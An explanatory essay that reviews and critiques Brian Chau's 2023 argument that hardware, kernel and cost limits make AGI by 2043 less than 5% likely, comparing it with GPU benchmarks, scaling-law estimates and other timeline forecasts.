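# Brian Chau's "Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning" and its case against short AGI timelines

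## Where the series came from and the ideas needed to follow it

In 2023 Brian Chau, a Canadian writer on technology and politics, announced *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, a three-part series of essays arguing against short AGI timelines. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the work people do, and a timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, usually given as the probability that it will arrive by a certain year. Chau held that the methods behind recent progress in AI were nearing their limits, and that people who expected AGI soon had assumed progress would continue at the same pace or faster.

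Chau graduated from the University of Waterloo, trained in pure mathematics and worked as a software engineer, according to the podcast notes collected in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of brian chau*. He also shares the record for the youngest Canadian to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He writes the Substack newsletter From the New World. In early 2024 he launched the Alliance for the Future, a think tank that aimed to keep government from holding back AI and now lists him as its former executive director. He had already warned in the 2023 essay that overregulation could stop progress altogether.

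Part one covers hardware. Chau left architecture, by which he means algorithms, for part two and data for part three. He expected all three to follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, then slows and levels off. He wrote that the methods in use had either stagnated already or would probably do so within ten years. In part one he gives evidence only for hardware, saying that he sees similar patterns in algorithms and data but will argue for them later. He calls GPT-4 OpenAI's latest release, so the text dates from 2023, March at the earliest. He published it in his newsletter and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He aimed it at the movement's members because he thought they overestimated the speed of AI development and should lower their estimates.

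### The 2043 question

Two essay contests had made "AGI by 2043" a standard question on that forum. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the first in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who announced it, put the chance of AGI by January 1, 2043 at 20% and offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 10% or up to 45%. The 20% was the probability at which he would have been roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet, and he said it was not based on a detailed model. He put the chance by 2100 at 60% and described the whole forecast as a rough trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year at the start of the period as at the end of the century. These figures are consistent, since a trapezoid of that shape with 60% by 2100 puts just under 20% before 2043.

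FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead told entrants that they were very unlikely to see any money and suggested they save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy, another large AI safety funder, would hold in 2023. That contest opened in March, but the EA Forum page on it gives the entry window as September 23, 2022 to May 31, 2023, so an essay written for the defunct prize could still qualify. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that there were 135 submissions and that six winning entries shared $225,000. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on the 2043 question, commented under the announcement that five of the six winners seemed to be about the risks of AI rather than timelines.

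Chau answers the contests' question with a figure of under 5%, which is below the Future Fund's lower threshold. He takes his definition of AGI from Open Philanthropy, which defines it as AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Beckstead's definition was slightly different. He imagined a world in which some computer program could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, and counted AGI as developed once AI systems powered an equally profound transformation. A system that could do the work but that hardly anyone used yet would meet Open Philanthropy's definition but might not meet Beckstead's.

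### Training and how to count it

A machine learning model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, as when someone asks ChatGPT a question, is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

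Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For standard language models a simple rule comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take about two weeks on a chip that performs 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would require a hundred times as much computation, or almost four years on the same chip.

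### Parallelization, GPUs and kernels

Developers avoid the four years by splitting the calculation into parts that run at the same time. This is called parallelization, and Chau considers it the most important mechanism behind AI progress in hardware, software and data.

Parallel computing works so well for training because most of the operations belong to matrix multiplications. A vector is a list of numbers, and a matrix is a grid of them. To multiply two matrices, a computer takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. The sum is one entry in the answer. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices gives a million entries, each of which requires a thousand multiplications. No entry depends on any other, so a computer with enough hardware could work on them all at once. Chau describes two other ways to divide the work. Separate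 components of a model can run on separate machines if neither depends on the other's output. Developers can also split up the input. For example, a self-driving car might process moving vehicles separately from fixed obstacles.

Parallelization is limited because a model's layers have to run in order, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, and because chips lose time passing results to one another. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of a job has to run in sequence, no number of chips can make the whole job more than 20 times faster. Parallelization also leaves the number of operations about the same even when it saves time, and somebody has to buy the extra chips. Chau later builds on this point.

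An ordinary computer's main processor, the CPU, has a few powerful cores suited to varied tasks. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different numbers. Engineers designed GPUs to draw three-dimensional graphics, which requires the same vector and matrix arithmetic as machine learning. *When Will We Spend Enough to Train Transformative AI*, another essay on the EA Forum, doubts that deep learning, the training of many-layered models, could have succeeded without consumer graphics cards. Google later built chips called TPUs solely for machine learning.

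A kernel is a small program, tuned to a particular chip, that carries out one operation of a model, such as a matrix multiplication. It specifies which of the chip's units handle which numbers and when data moves in and out of memory. If the kernel is badly written, much of the GPU sits idle waiting for data. Kernels are software, but Chau counts them as hardware, while noting that some researchers would not. Much of what he says about "hardware" in part one concerns kernels.

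### Scaling laws and two meanings of "diminishing returns"

To find out what extra compute buys, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results. The fitted formula is a scaling law, and a common form is

prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants that come out of the fit. E is the error that would be left even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. If developers increase both in step, the error above E falls roughly as a small power of compute.

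In an example from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-generated computer programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. The failure rate thus fell from about 35% to about 25%, or to about 0.71 times its previous level. If every further tenfold increase in budget reduced failures by the same proportion, about 18% of programs would fail at $1 billion and about 13% at $10 billion. The successive gains would be about ten, seven and five percentage points, and each would cost ten times as much as the one before. This projection is only an illustration, because two data points cannot establish a law and a pass rate is a different quantity from prediction error.

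This is diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense, where each extra unit of compute yields less than the one before. The economist Scott Sumner applied the idea to AI in November 2024 in *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, on Econlib. He reasoned that someone who had fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books would not know even twice as much economics after absorbing a hundred. He had in mind a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes and that other leading developers were also seeing smaller gains from their spending.

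Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes often about scaling, replied in the comments on Econlib that none of this was news to anyone in the field. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote, and developers had used exactly those power laws to design their models. Returns below what the laws predict would be news, and the rumors seemed to suggest this was happening. A one-line post on Gwern's own site, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, uses the phrase only to mean "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

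The two meanings call for different evidence. On the hypothetical curve above, a billion-dollar model is expected to fail 18% of the time, so a model that does so fits the curve even if the improvement looks small for the price. A 24% failure rate would be worse than the curve predicts. Even then, the disappointing result could have several causes, which Gwern went through in his Econlib comment. The training run might have broken down, or the model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than expected. It might have predicted text as well as expected without improving on benchmarks, or improved on benchmarks without impressing its users. Or perhaps the developer had not scaled up much. Compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a model with only ten times GPT-4's compute could disappoint people and still follow the scaling laws.

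Ordinary diminishing returns are not much of an argument against AGI by 2043, because forecasters had already allowed for them. Beckstead did so explicitly, suggesting that his trapezoid might be explained by inputs to AI growing exponentially while progress rises with their logarithm. Each tenfold increase in inputs would then add the same amount of progress, so progress would be steady as long as those increases came at regular intervals. He also allowed for some slowdown in the inputs, which is one reason for the trapezoid to slope downward, though he said he trusted the overall shape more than this explanation of it.

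A critic who wants a figure far below 20% therefore needs a stronger argument, which could be that AGI requires more scaling than Beckstead supposed, that returns will fall below what the scaling laws predict, or that the inputs will slow sooner and more sharply than he allowed. Part one of Chau's series mostly makes the last argument, focusing on how fast chips and kernels can keep improving and how long anyone can afford to buy more chips. One difficulty, which Chau partly concedes, is that growth in one input can make up for a slowdown in another. Spending, price-performance (the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys) and algorithmic progress (which lets a model reach the same performance with less compute) multiply together. Even if Chau is right about hardware, the other two could still grow, and the forecast for 2043 depends on all three.

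## The 2023 argument that chips and low-level code were running out of easy gains

Chau begins his hardware argument with a short history. For a long time researchers ran machine learning on general-purpose CPUs, and moving to GPUs made training and inference several times faster. In 2007 Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI chips, released CUDA, programming tools that gave people much more direct control over its GPUs. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of ready-made kernels for common neural network operations, and in 2016 Google made its TPUs public. Chau dates serious work on machine learning hardware to the early and middle 2010s, with a significant advance late in the decade.

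Much of the improvement came from removing waste. Programmers write in languages such as Python, which chips can't execute directly, so other programs translate their code in several stages into the chip's own instructions. The translation follows fixed rules, and Chau says it often produces orders of magnitude more instructions than a person translating by hand would need. He compares this to a nuclear power plant that uses all its electricity to power the world's largest flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Connecting the plant directly to the grid would save a great deal of energy, but that saving can be made only once.

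*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which describes a rebuilt version of a program that learns to play Atari games, reports a small example of a speedup from low-level code. On the same machine, the new version trained at about 985 frames per second with the cuDNN library and about 268 without it. Adding the library thus made training about 3.7 times faster, a gain that could be made only once.

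Chau's argument about one-time gains is also why he objects when people rely on Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. He attributes that doubling mostly to materials science, but credits most of the improvement in machine learning hardware to how engineers organize specialized chips for parallel work. Transistor density kept rising for decades, whereas redesigning a chip around matrix multiplication is closer to a one-time gain. If most past gains came from such redesigns, past growth is a poor guide to future growth.

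The two are harder to separate than Chau suggests, because engineers need transistors to build the extra arithmetic units. *Benchmarking the Nvidia GPU Lineage* (Svedin, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found that Nvidia's chips generally did more arithmetic per square millimeter as transistor density increased, in line with Moore's law. Chau relies on this study more than any other and calls it arguably the highest-quality comparison of hardware over time.

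### What the GPU study measured

Svedin and colleagues, at KTH in Stockholm, timed 15 programs on eight Nvidia GPUs released between 2014 and 2020. Four were data-center chips and four were for workstations or consumers. The programs came from Rodinia, a standard collection that includes fluid dynamics, medical imaging and graph search. Only one of the 15, which trains a simple neural network, carries the label of machine learning. The averages that matter most for Chau's argument are these:

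| Upgrade | Years | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| K80 to P100 (data center) | 2014 to 2016 | 3.95× |
| GTX 1050 Ti to RTX 2060 Super (consumer) | 2016 to 2019 | 3.36× |
| V100 to A100 (data center) | 2017 to 2020 | 1.34× |

Chau reads the results as showing that industrial chips improved most with the P100 and V100, in 2016 and 2017, while consumer chips improved most with the latest model tested. He thinks consumer products were simply late to reach the frontier, and says this matches what he hears from researchers and engineers.

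Both large speed-ups overstate the progress between chip generations. The step from the K80 to the P100 skips a generation because Svedin and colleagues had no chip from it. They also used only one of the K80's two processors. Among the consumer cards, the RTX 2060 Super has a chip more than three times as large as the GTX 1050 Ti's but about the same computing speed per square millimeter, so the speed-up comes mostly from the larger chip.

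The A100's weak result is harder to dismiss. Svedin and colleagues had expected it to be at least 1.38 times as fast as the V100, because its basic arithmetic was faster by that factor and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, was 1.73 times as high. They suggested that it might have fallen short because the compilers for the new chip were immature, because Rodinia was a poor test (some of its kernels finished within milliseconds), or because Nvidia had put its effort into deep learning instead.

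If the last explanation is right, the study is evidence of where Nvidia was focusing its effort, and only weak evidence about AI hardware. The researchers wanted to know what the A100 offered people who were *not* doing AI, since Nvidia's advertised gains of up to 2.7 times often came from AI applications. From the V100 onward, Nvidia's data-center chips contained tensor cores, units that only multiply small matrices. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) lists the V100 at 31.4 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic without tensor cores and 125 trillion with them. A benchmark that doesn't use tensor cores therefore misses three quarters of the chip's speed for AI.

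The same source gives 21.2 trillion for the P100, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 312 trillion for the A100 and 990 trillion for the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, before Chau wrote. Peak speed for AI rose about 5.9 times from the P100 to the V100, 2.5 times from the V100 to the A100, and 3.2 times from the A100 to the H100. The biggest jump came in 2017, as Chau's account would predict, and was largely due to the addition of tensor cores, a new kind of unit that Nvidia could introduce only once. But the two later jumps were between chips that already had tensor cores, and the second was larger than the first. Although real programs rarely reach these peaks and memory bandwidth grew more slowly, by about 1.7 and then 2.2 times, this is not the pattern of a one-time gain. Google's TPUs, which were specialized from the start, gained about fifty times in peak 16-bit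 speed per chip and about thirty times in performance per watt between 2017 and 2025, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

A passage that Chau quotes also suggests that some easy gains from specializing chips remained in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, observed that neither the A100 nor Google's TPUv4 could have been designed with large language models in mind. A commenter on the EA Forum added that a new chip design usually takes two or three years, and that a company has to believe the workload will still exist when the chip goes on sale. Designers had therefore only just begun to specialize chips for the models that mattered most.

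Chau warned that studies use different models and test conditions, so nobody can combine their numbers into a single ranking. He expected his figures to narrow the range of possibilities only slightly, and wanted to show only that the evidence was compatible with his account. He also considered Google's 2017 claim that TPUs ran its workloads 15 to 30 times faster than a standard combination of GPU and CPU. He suspected exaggeration, and wrote that he was not sure what to make of it.

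Another EA Forum commenter thought the GPU study was not strong evidence in any direction. Industrial progress had apparently slowed and consumer progress had sped up, but both findings came from only four data points and had wide error bars. That objection seems right, because with so few chips, one skipped generation or one unusually large processor can produce the whole pattern.

### The longer record of price-performance

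The same commenter preferred a larger dataset, *Trends in GPU price performance* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). At that rate, a dollar buys nearly seventy times as much speed after fifteen years. For 26 GPUs common in machine learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better cards. For the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

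The commenter asked Chau whether he expected this trend to continue and, if not, why. His essay partly answers this by saying that the gains from specialization can come only once, but the trend hardly depends on those gains. Epoch AI used ordinary 32-bit speeds, which exclude most of the benefit of tensor cores, and still found growth only slightly slower than Moore's law. Cheaper and denser transistors could account for most of that growth. To argue that the trend would break, Chau would have needed to argue that transistor improvements were ending, but he had set that subject aside. He returns to it only near the end of the essay, where he mentions that the doubling period of Moore's law has repeatedly lengthened.

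The Epoch figures have their own weakness as a reply to Chau, because a single line fitted to fifteen years of data would barely move if progress had slowed in the last two or three, when Chau thinks it did. The longer doubling time for the best GPUs also slightly supports his view. Epoch AI did not claim to forecast anything. A separate estimate for 16-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what AI uses, gave a doubling time of 2.3 years, but its interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years is too wide to rule out either a speed-up or a slowdown.

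Chau also used a January 2023 blog post by Tim Dettmers as a source on prices, and concluded from it that newer hardware was somewhat *less* efficient per dollar. Both findings can be true, because shops and second-hand sellers mark old cards down when new ones appear. An old card may therefore be the better bargain on a given day, even though a dollar buys much more computing than it did five years earlier.

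Chau treats data processed per second, per watt and per dollar as one loose measure of "speed", because he thinks none is likely to improve much faster than the others. A later Epoch study of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, roughly supports this. It found doubling times of 2.3 years for speed, 2.1 for speed per dollar and 3 for energy efficiency. But small differences compound, and ten years at those rates would multiply speed per dollar by about 27 and energy efficiency by about 10.

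The price trend also bears on Chau's complaint that people who expect AGI soon assume ever faster progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines compares the computation needed for AGI with various biological quantities. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, which Epoch AI notes was close to its own result. Cotra believed that price-performance had doubled only every three to four years in the preceding decade, and so assumed some recovery but not that hardware would keep accelerating.

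### Kernels

Chau applies the flashlight comparison to kernels as well. He argues that a very good engineer may write a slightly faster kernel than a junior engineer, but that this gap is tiny compared with the gap between the junior engineer's kernel and one that a compiler generates automatically. Most of the gain has been achieved once somebody competent has tuned the common operations by hand. He concludes that kernel optimization "has exhausted its low-hanging fruit".

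Two commenters on the EA Forum replied that this could be true but that they were not sure what the argument for it was. They had a point, since the essay offers an analogy but no measurements of kernels over time. *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning* (2019) did report evidence for it. A new version of CUDA made ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, 8% faster and the other real workloads less than 1% faster. The paper attributes these small gains to the maturity of the GPU platform, and it found larger gains from software updates for TPUs, which were much newer. In the same tests, using numbers with fewer bits more than doubled the speed of some image networks, a far larger gain than the new version of CUDA gave.

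One of the two commenters recalled that around 2015, cuDNN already reached more than 90% of a chip's maximum speed on at least some convolutional networks, the usual models for images at the time. A kernel at 90% of the maximum can become at most 1.11 times faster, so the easy gains for those workloads were gone about eight years before Chau made his argument.

This supports his premise but weakens his conclusion. If kernel gains on leading workloads had largely run out by 2015, they cannot have driven the later progress, which included GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Better chips kept raising the maximum speed, by a factor of about 47 in 16-bit arithmetic between the P100 and the H100, and developers bought more of them. Chau's argument requires kernels to have been an important source of growth until recently, so that losing them would now slow progress. The commenter's recollection suggests that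 the field lost much of that source early and hardly slowed down.

But the recollection covers only some workloads, and it describes a time before the transformer, the design behind modern language models. New models and new chips both create new work for kernel writers. For example, the A100 can copy data from its main memory to the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units while they keep calculating, but only if the programmer writes code to use this feature. Svedin and colleagues found that using it carefully could improve some of the A100's disappointing results. Kernel gains therefore look less like a one-time improvement than Chau suggests, because some waste returns with every new generation of hardware and engineers have to remove it again.

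### The kernel curse

This tuning has a side effect that Chau calls "the kernel curse." A model that uses familiar operations runs fast immediately, but one that needs new operations runs slowly until somebody writes kernels for them. Researchers therefore experiment with what is already fast and neglect the rest. Chau expects this to make research more incremental and to delay any new design that does win acceptance.

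If a new design needs half as many operations as the standard one, but its untuned kernels run at a quarter of the speed, it will take twice as long to train. A researcher who compares training times may drop it without learning that it was the better idea. A fourfold gap in kernel speed is realistic, given the 3.7-fold difference that cuDNN made to the Atari program.

How much this slows the field depends on who has to pay for the kernels. It is a serious obstacle for a graduate student with an unusual idea and one GPU, but a company about to spend many millions of dollars on a training run can hire people to write the kernels. The curse should therefore do the most harm early, when an idea has too little evidence to attract that money. This harm is hard to measure because nobody sees the designs that researchers abandoned.

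The transformer offers evidence both for and against Chau's argument. It displaced recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, so a new design could evidently replace an established one. One of the commenters gave its easier parallelization as a key benefit. But a transformer spends most of its time on matrix multiplications, for which excellent kernels already existed, so it succeeded partly because it suited the hardware and software of the day. That fits Chau's claim that existing kernels steer research. It fits less well with his expectation that such research will be incremental, since the transformer was one of the most important changes in the history of machine learning.

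Chau also argued that specialized chips and instruction sets would split the field, since each favors its own set of operations. The commenter who remembered cuDNN doubted this, arguing that companies design such chips after studying the workloads and concluding that they can do better, and that competition might push every manufacturer to spend more time on kernels. The other commenter agreed that the curse discourages experiments but drew the opposite conclusion, because if AI programming assistants learned to optimize kernels, experiments would take less work and new algorithms could compete with old ones on equal terms. The commenter called the rise of these assistants the most relevant trend of the next five years. On that view, the kernel curse was a shortage of skilled labor, and AI models might soon do the work, even though Chau expected their progress to slow.

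## The cost of larger models and the forecast for 2043

In Chau's account, the top laboratories had never been seriously short of hardware, but they lacked people who knew how to split a model into parts that could run at the same time. "This is about to change," he wrote. He argued that parallelization rarely reduces the total work, so once engineers have learned to split models well, the main obstacle is the price of the chips. He allowed an exception for sparse matrix multiplication, which saves work by skipping the zeros in a matrix, and said he would probably discuss it in part two.

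### The SemiAnalysis estimate

To show how much training larger models could cost, Chau quotes Dylan Patel's *The AI Brick Wall*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in January 2023. Patel estimated the cost of training dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, on Nvidia A100 GPUs. A model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and take about three months to train on 100,000 A100s. A model with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years, even on a million A100s.

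Ten times the parameters thus cost a hundred times as much, because the larger model also needs more data. Patel assumed that developers would follow the Chinchilla rule, which researchers at Google DeepMind worked out by training models of many sizes. For a given amount of compute, they found it best to increase parameters and data in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With six operations per parameter per token, the two runs need:

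1 trillion parameters: 6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

10 trillion parameters: 6 × 10^13 × (20 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

Patel's figures follow from his assumptions. He assumed that large training runs achieve 40% to 60% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations a second, and that each chip costs $1.50 an hour. At half the peak, 100,000 chips perform 1.56 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the smaller run in 89 days, at a cost of about $320 million. A million chips finish the larger run in about two years and five months, at a cost of about $32 billion.

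The assumption that the chips would run at half their peak speed was a little optimistic. SemiAnalysis later estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on some 20,000 A100s in 90 to 100 days, which implies just over 40% of peak speed. By that estimate, Patel's smaller run would need almost six times GPT-4's compute, and the larger one about 560 times.

No developer would wait two years for a model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, since the hardware and software might be obsolete by the end. To train faster, a developer has to buy more chips, and finishing the larger run in three months would take about ten million A100s. Patel put the price of the servers at hundreds of billions of dollars and called the project impractical. Chau's quotation stops just before this passage,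 which would have helped his case.

### What the estimate holds fixed

Patel's limit applied to one chip, one kind of model, one training method and the budgets of early 2023. He placed it between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, but added that new hardware was coming and that model designs would keep improving. He also promised in the article's subtitle to explain how GPT-4 would exceed it. Chau agreed that better designs could raise the limit, but he still took the estimate as an example of unconstrained growth turning into a tradeoff.

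The H100 had already succeeded the A100. SemiAnalysis puts the peak speed of 100,000 H100s at 99 × 10^18 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and laboratories achieved about 40% of that on very large models. At that rate, a million H100s would finish the larger run in just under a year. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak but lowers the achieved share to about 35%, they would need about 200 days. An H100 costs more than an A100, so the cost of the run would fall by a smaller proportion than its duration.

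*GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, July 2023) reported that GPT-4 was not dense either. According to the report, it had more than a trillion parameters but was sparse, meaning that it used only some of them for each token. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time needs about a tenth of the compute to train on the same data as a dense model of the same size. Chau could not have checked this in detail because OpenAI had kept the design secret, but the most advanced model he mentions had apparently avoided the kind of scaling whose cost he quoted.

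Patel also changed his mind about budgets. In the same article, Patel and Wong called training costs "irrelevant" and predicted that several companies would train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion within a few years. They pointed out that Meta was already spending more than $16 billion a year on its virtual-reality "Metaverse". They now thought inference was the real constraint. A dense model has to load every parameter from memory to generate each token, and they calculated that a server with eight H100s could not run a trillion-parameter dense model fast enough to keep up with one quick reader. Chau might have done better to make this argument, because the definition of AGI he uses requires AI to work at roughly human cost, which depends more on inference than on training.

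The essay's full subtitle is "Hardware Development and the Physical Frontier", but the frontier Chau describes is mainly the cost of chips, and he says little about energy. He mentions the electricity that chips use to pass data to one another, but doesn't estimate how much power larger models would need or whether anyone could supply it. In another sentence that Chau left out, Patel wrote that a million A100s and their network would draw more power than a nuclear reactor generates (typically about a gigawatt). That was a large amount in 2023, but less than three years later *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described the first gigawatt data center.

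### From the cost of chips to a forecast

Chau then turns from hardware to AI as a whole, where he thinks progress "is slowing down or close to slowing down" and will stall within ten years. He therefore argues that economists should assume AI will stay relatively close to what it could do in 2023. He also bases his forecast of a less than 5% chance of AGI by 2043 on this slowdown.

These conclusions all depend on the parts he promised on algorithms and data, because progress in either could make up for slower chips. Data matters even to the SemiAnalysis example, since a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video, audio and repeated use of the same text. The low end of that range is only twice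 what the model would need.

Even if all three inputs follow S-curves, the forecast depends on how high the curves go, and little can be inferred about that from their early stretches. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year reaches about 7.5 after three years if its ceiling is 100, and about 8.0 if its ceiling is 10,000. After ten years the two values are 91 and 929. Somebody with three years of noisy measurements could not tell which curve the quantity was following. Chau's ten-year limit also leaves room for a great deal of progress before the stall, and he doesn't say how far short of AGI that progress would end.

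The size of the drop from Beckstead's 20% to 5% is another problem. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 5% to odds of 1 to 19, so the evidence has to be almost five times as likely if AGI does not arrive by 2043 as if it does. But Chau expected his hardware data to narrow the possibilities only slightly.

Near the end of the essay, Chau gives a better reason for a low figure. He writes that progress in manufacturing, transport, chemistry, medicine and many other fields has slowed drastically, and that when a general pattern agrees with the detailed data, only truly exceptional circumstances should overturn it. Someone who starts from that pattern might begin well below 20% and need little persuading about GPUs. But their estimate would then rest mostly on the comparison with other fields, which Chau covers in two sentences.

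### A lower forecast, with the steps written out

Ted Sanders's entry in the Open Philanthropy contest reached an even lower figure by a different method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed ten things that had to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it had already happened:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
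|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
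| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest probability concerns the price of inference. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. They were very unsure how much computation an AGI would need, and allowed that it might need 10,000 times less than a brain or 10,000 times more. Their hardware argument is more developed than Chau's. Sanders had a doctorate in applied physics and had researched possible successors to the silicon transistor.

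Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". Their ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%, and reaching Beckstead's 20% would require a mean of about 85%. The method is fair only if the list omits no alternative route to AGI and each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps. They said they had met both conditions. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. Readers can still doubt that anyone can picture such a world well enough to judge the later steps. If AGI algorithms, fast learning and cheap inference had already been invented, success with robots might be much more likely than their estimate of 60%.

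They also read the contest's definition of AGI more strictly than Chau may have intended. They take it to require that AGI be in use on a large scale by 2043 and do physical jobs as well as office ones. Chau quotes the same definition without saying whether it includes robots.

The comparison shows that a low forecast need not depend much on a slowdown. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements in AI over the next 20 years" and still arrived at a probability below 1%. A critic can also change one number in their table and recalculate the total, which would rise to about 5% if both hardware steps were certain. Chau offers no similar breakdown. He names other factors, such as the complexity of human thinking and the difficulty of bringing together information scattered across institutions, but attaches no numbers to them. In his defense, Beckstead's 20% did not come from a detailed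 model either, and a single overall judgment avoids the errors that can build up over ten uncertain steps.

### Spending and algorithms

A commenter on the EA Forum had also once argued that AI progress would soon slow, but lost confidence in that view when other people's forecasts did better. The commenter accepted that companies might never spend more than $10 billion on a training run, but thought OpenAI might get the $100 billion investment it had been talking about if AI became hugely profitable within a few years. Algorithmic progress was also halving the compute needed for a given level of performance, every 16 months by one estimate and every nine months by another.

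In the SemiAnalysis example, one halving every 16 months would cut the cost of matching the 10-trillion-parameter model from $30 billion to $300 million in about nine years, even if chips did not improve. One halving every nine months would do so in five years. Cheaper chips would also lower the cost, but more slowly. If speed per dollar kept doubling every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI found for the years up to 2021, the same run would cost about $110 million by 2043. If it doubled half as often, the run would cost about $1.8 billion, which the largest technology companies could have afforded in 2023. The cost of this run is therefore a good argument for expecting delay, but a weak one for expecting delay past 2043 unless progress in both chips and algorithms nearly stops.

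Chau could reply that nobody knows whether a model of this size would be an AGI. Another tenfold increase in parameters would raise the cost to $3 trillion at the same prices, roughly 3% of the world's yearly output. Spending can't grow much faster than the economy for long, so it too has to follow an S-curve. This limit seems to be the strongest part of his cost argument, and it doesn't depend on the A100.

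The commenter supplied part of the answer on algorithms. The halving times measure how quickly researchers find more efficient ways to reach performance already achieved, and the commenter was not sure how far they apply to new levels of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a later post whose writer claims no expertise, puts improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps tenfold, excluding the transformer. Halving every 16 months for seven years would have given an almost fortyfold improvement. If the post is right, the field had one very large gain and then much smaller ones, as Chau would expect. But the tenfold figure leaves out several other kinds of improvement, and the same post describes a program that matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the original training cost.

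### Predicting when an S-curve will bend

Scott Alexander criticized the general form of this argument, without mentioning Chau, in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Alexander agrees that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but says this gives no reason to expect it to flatten just when somebody is analyzing it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power, but both trends continued.

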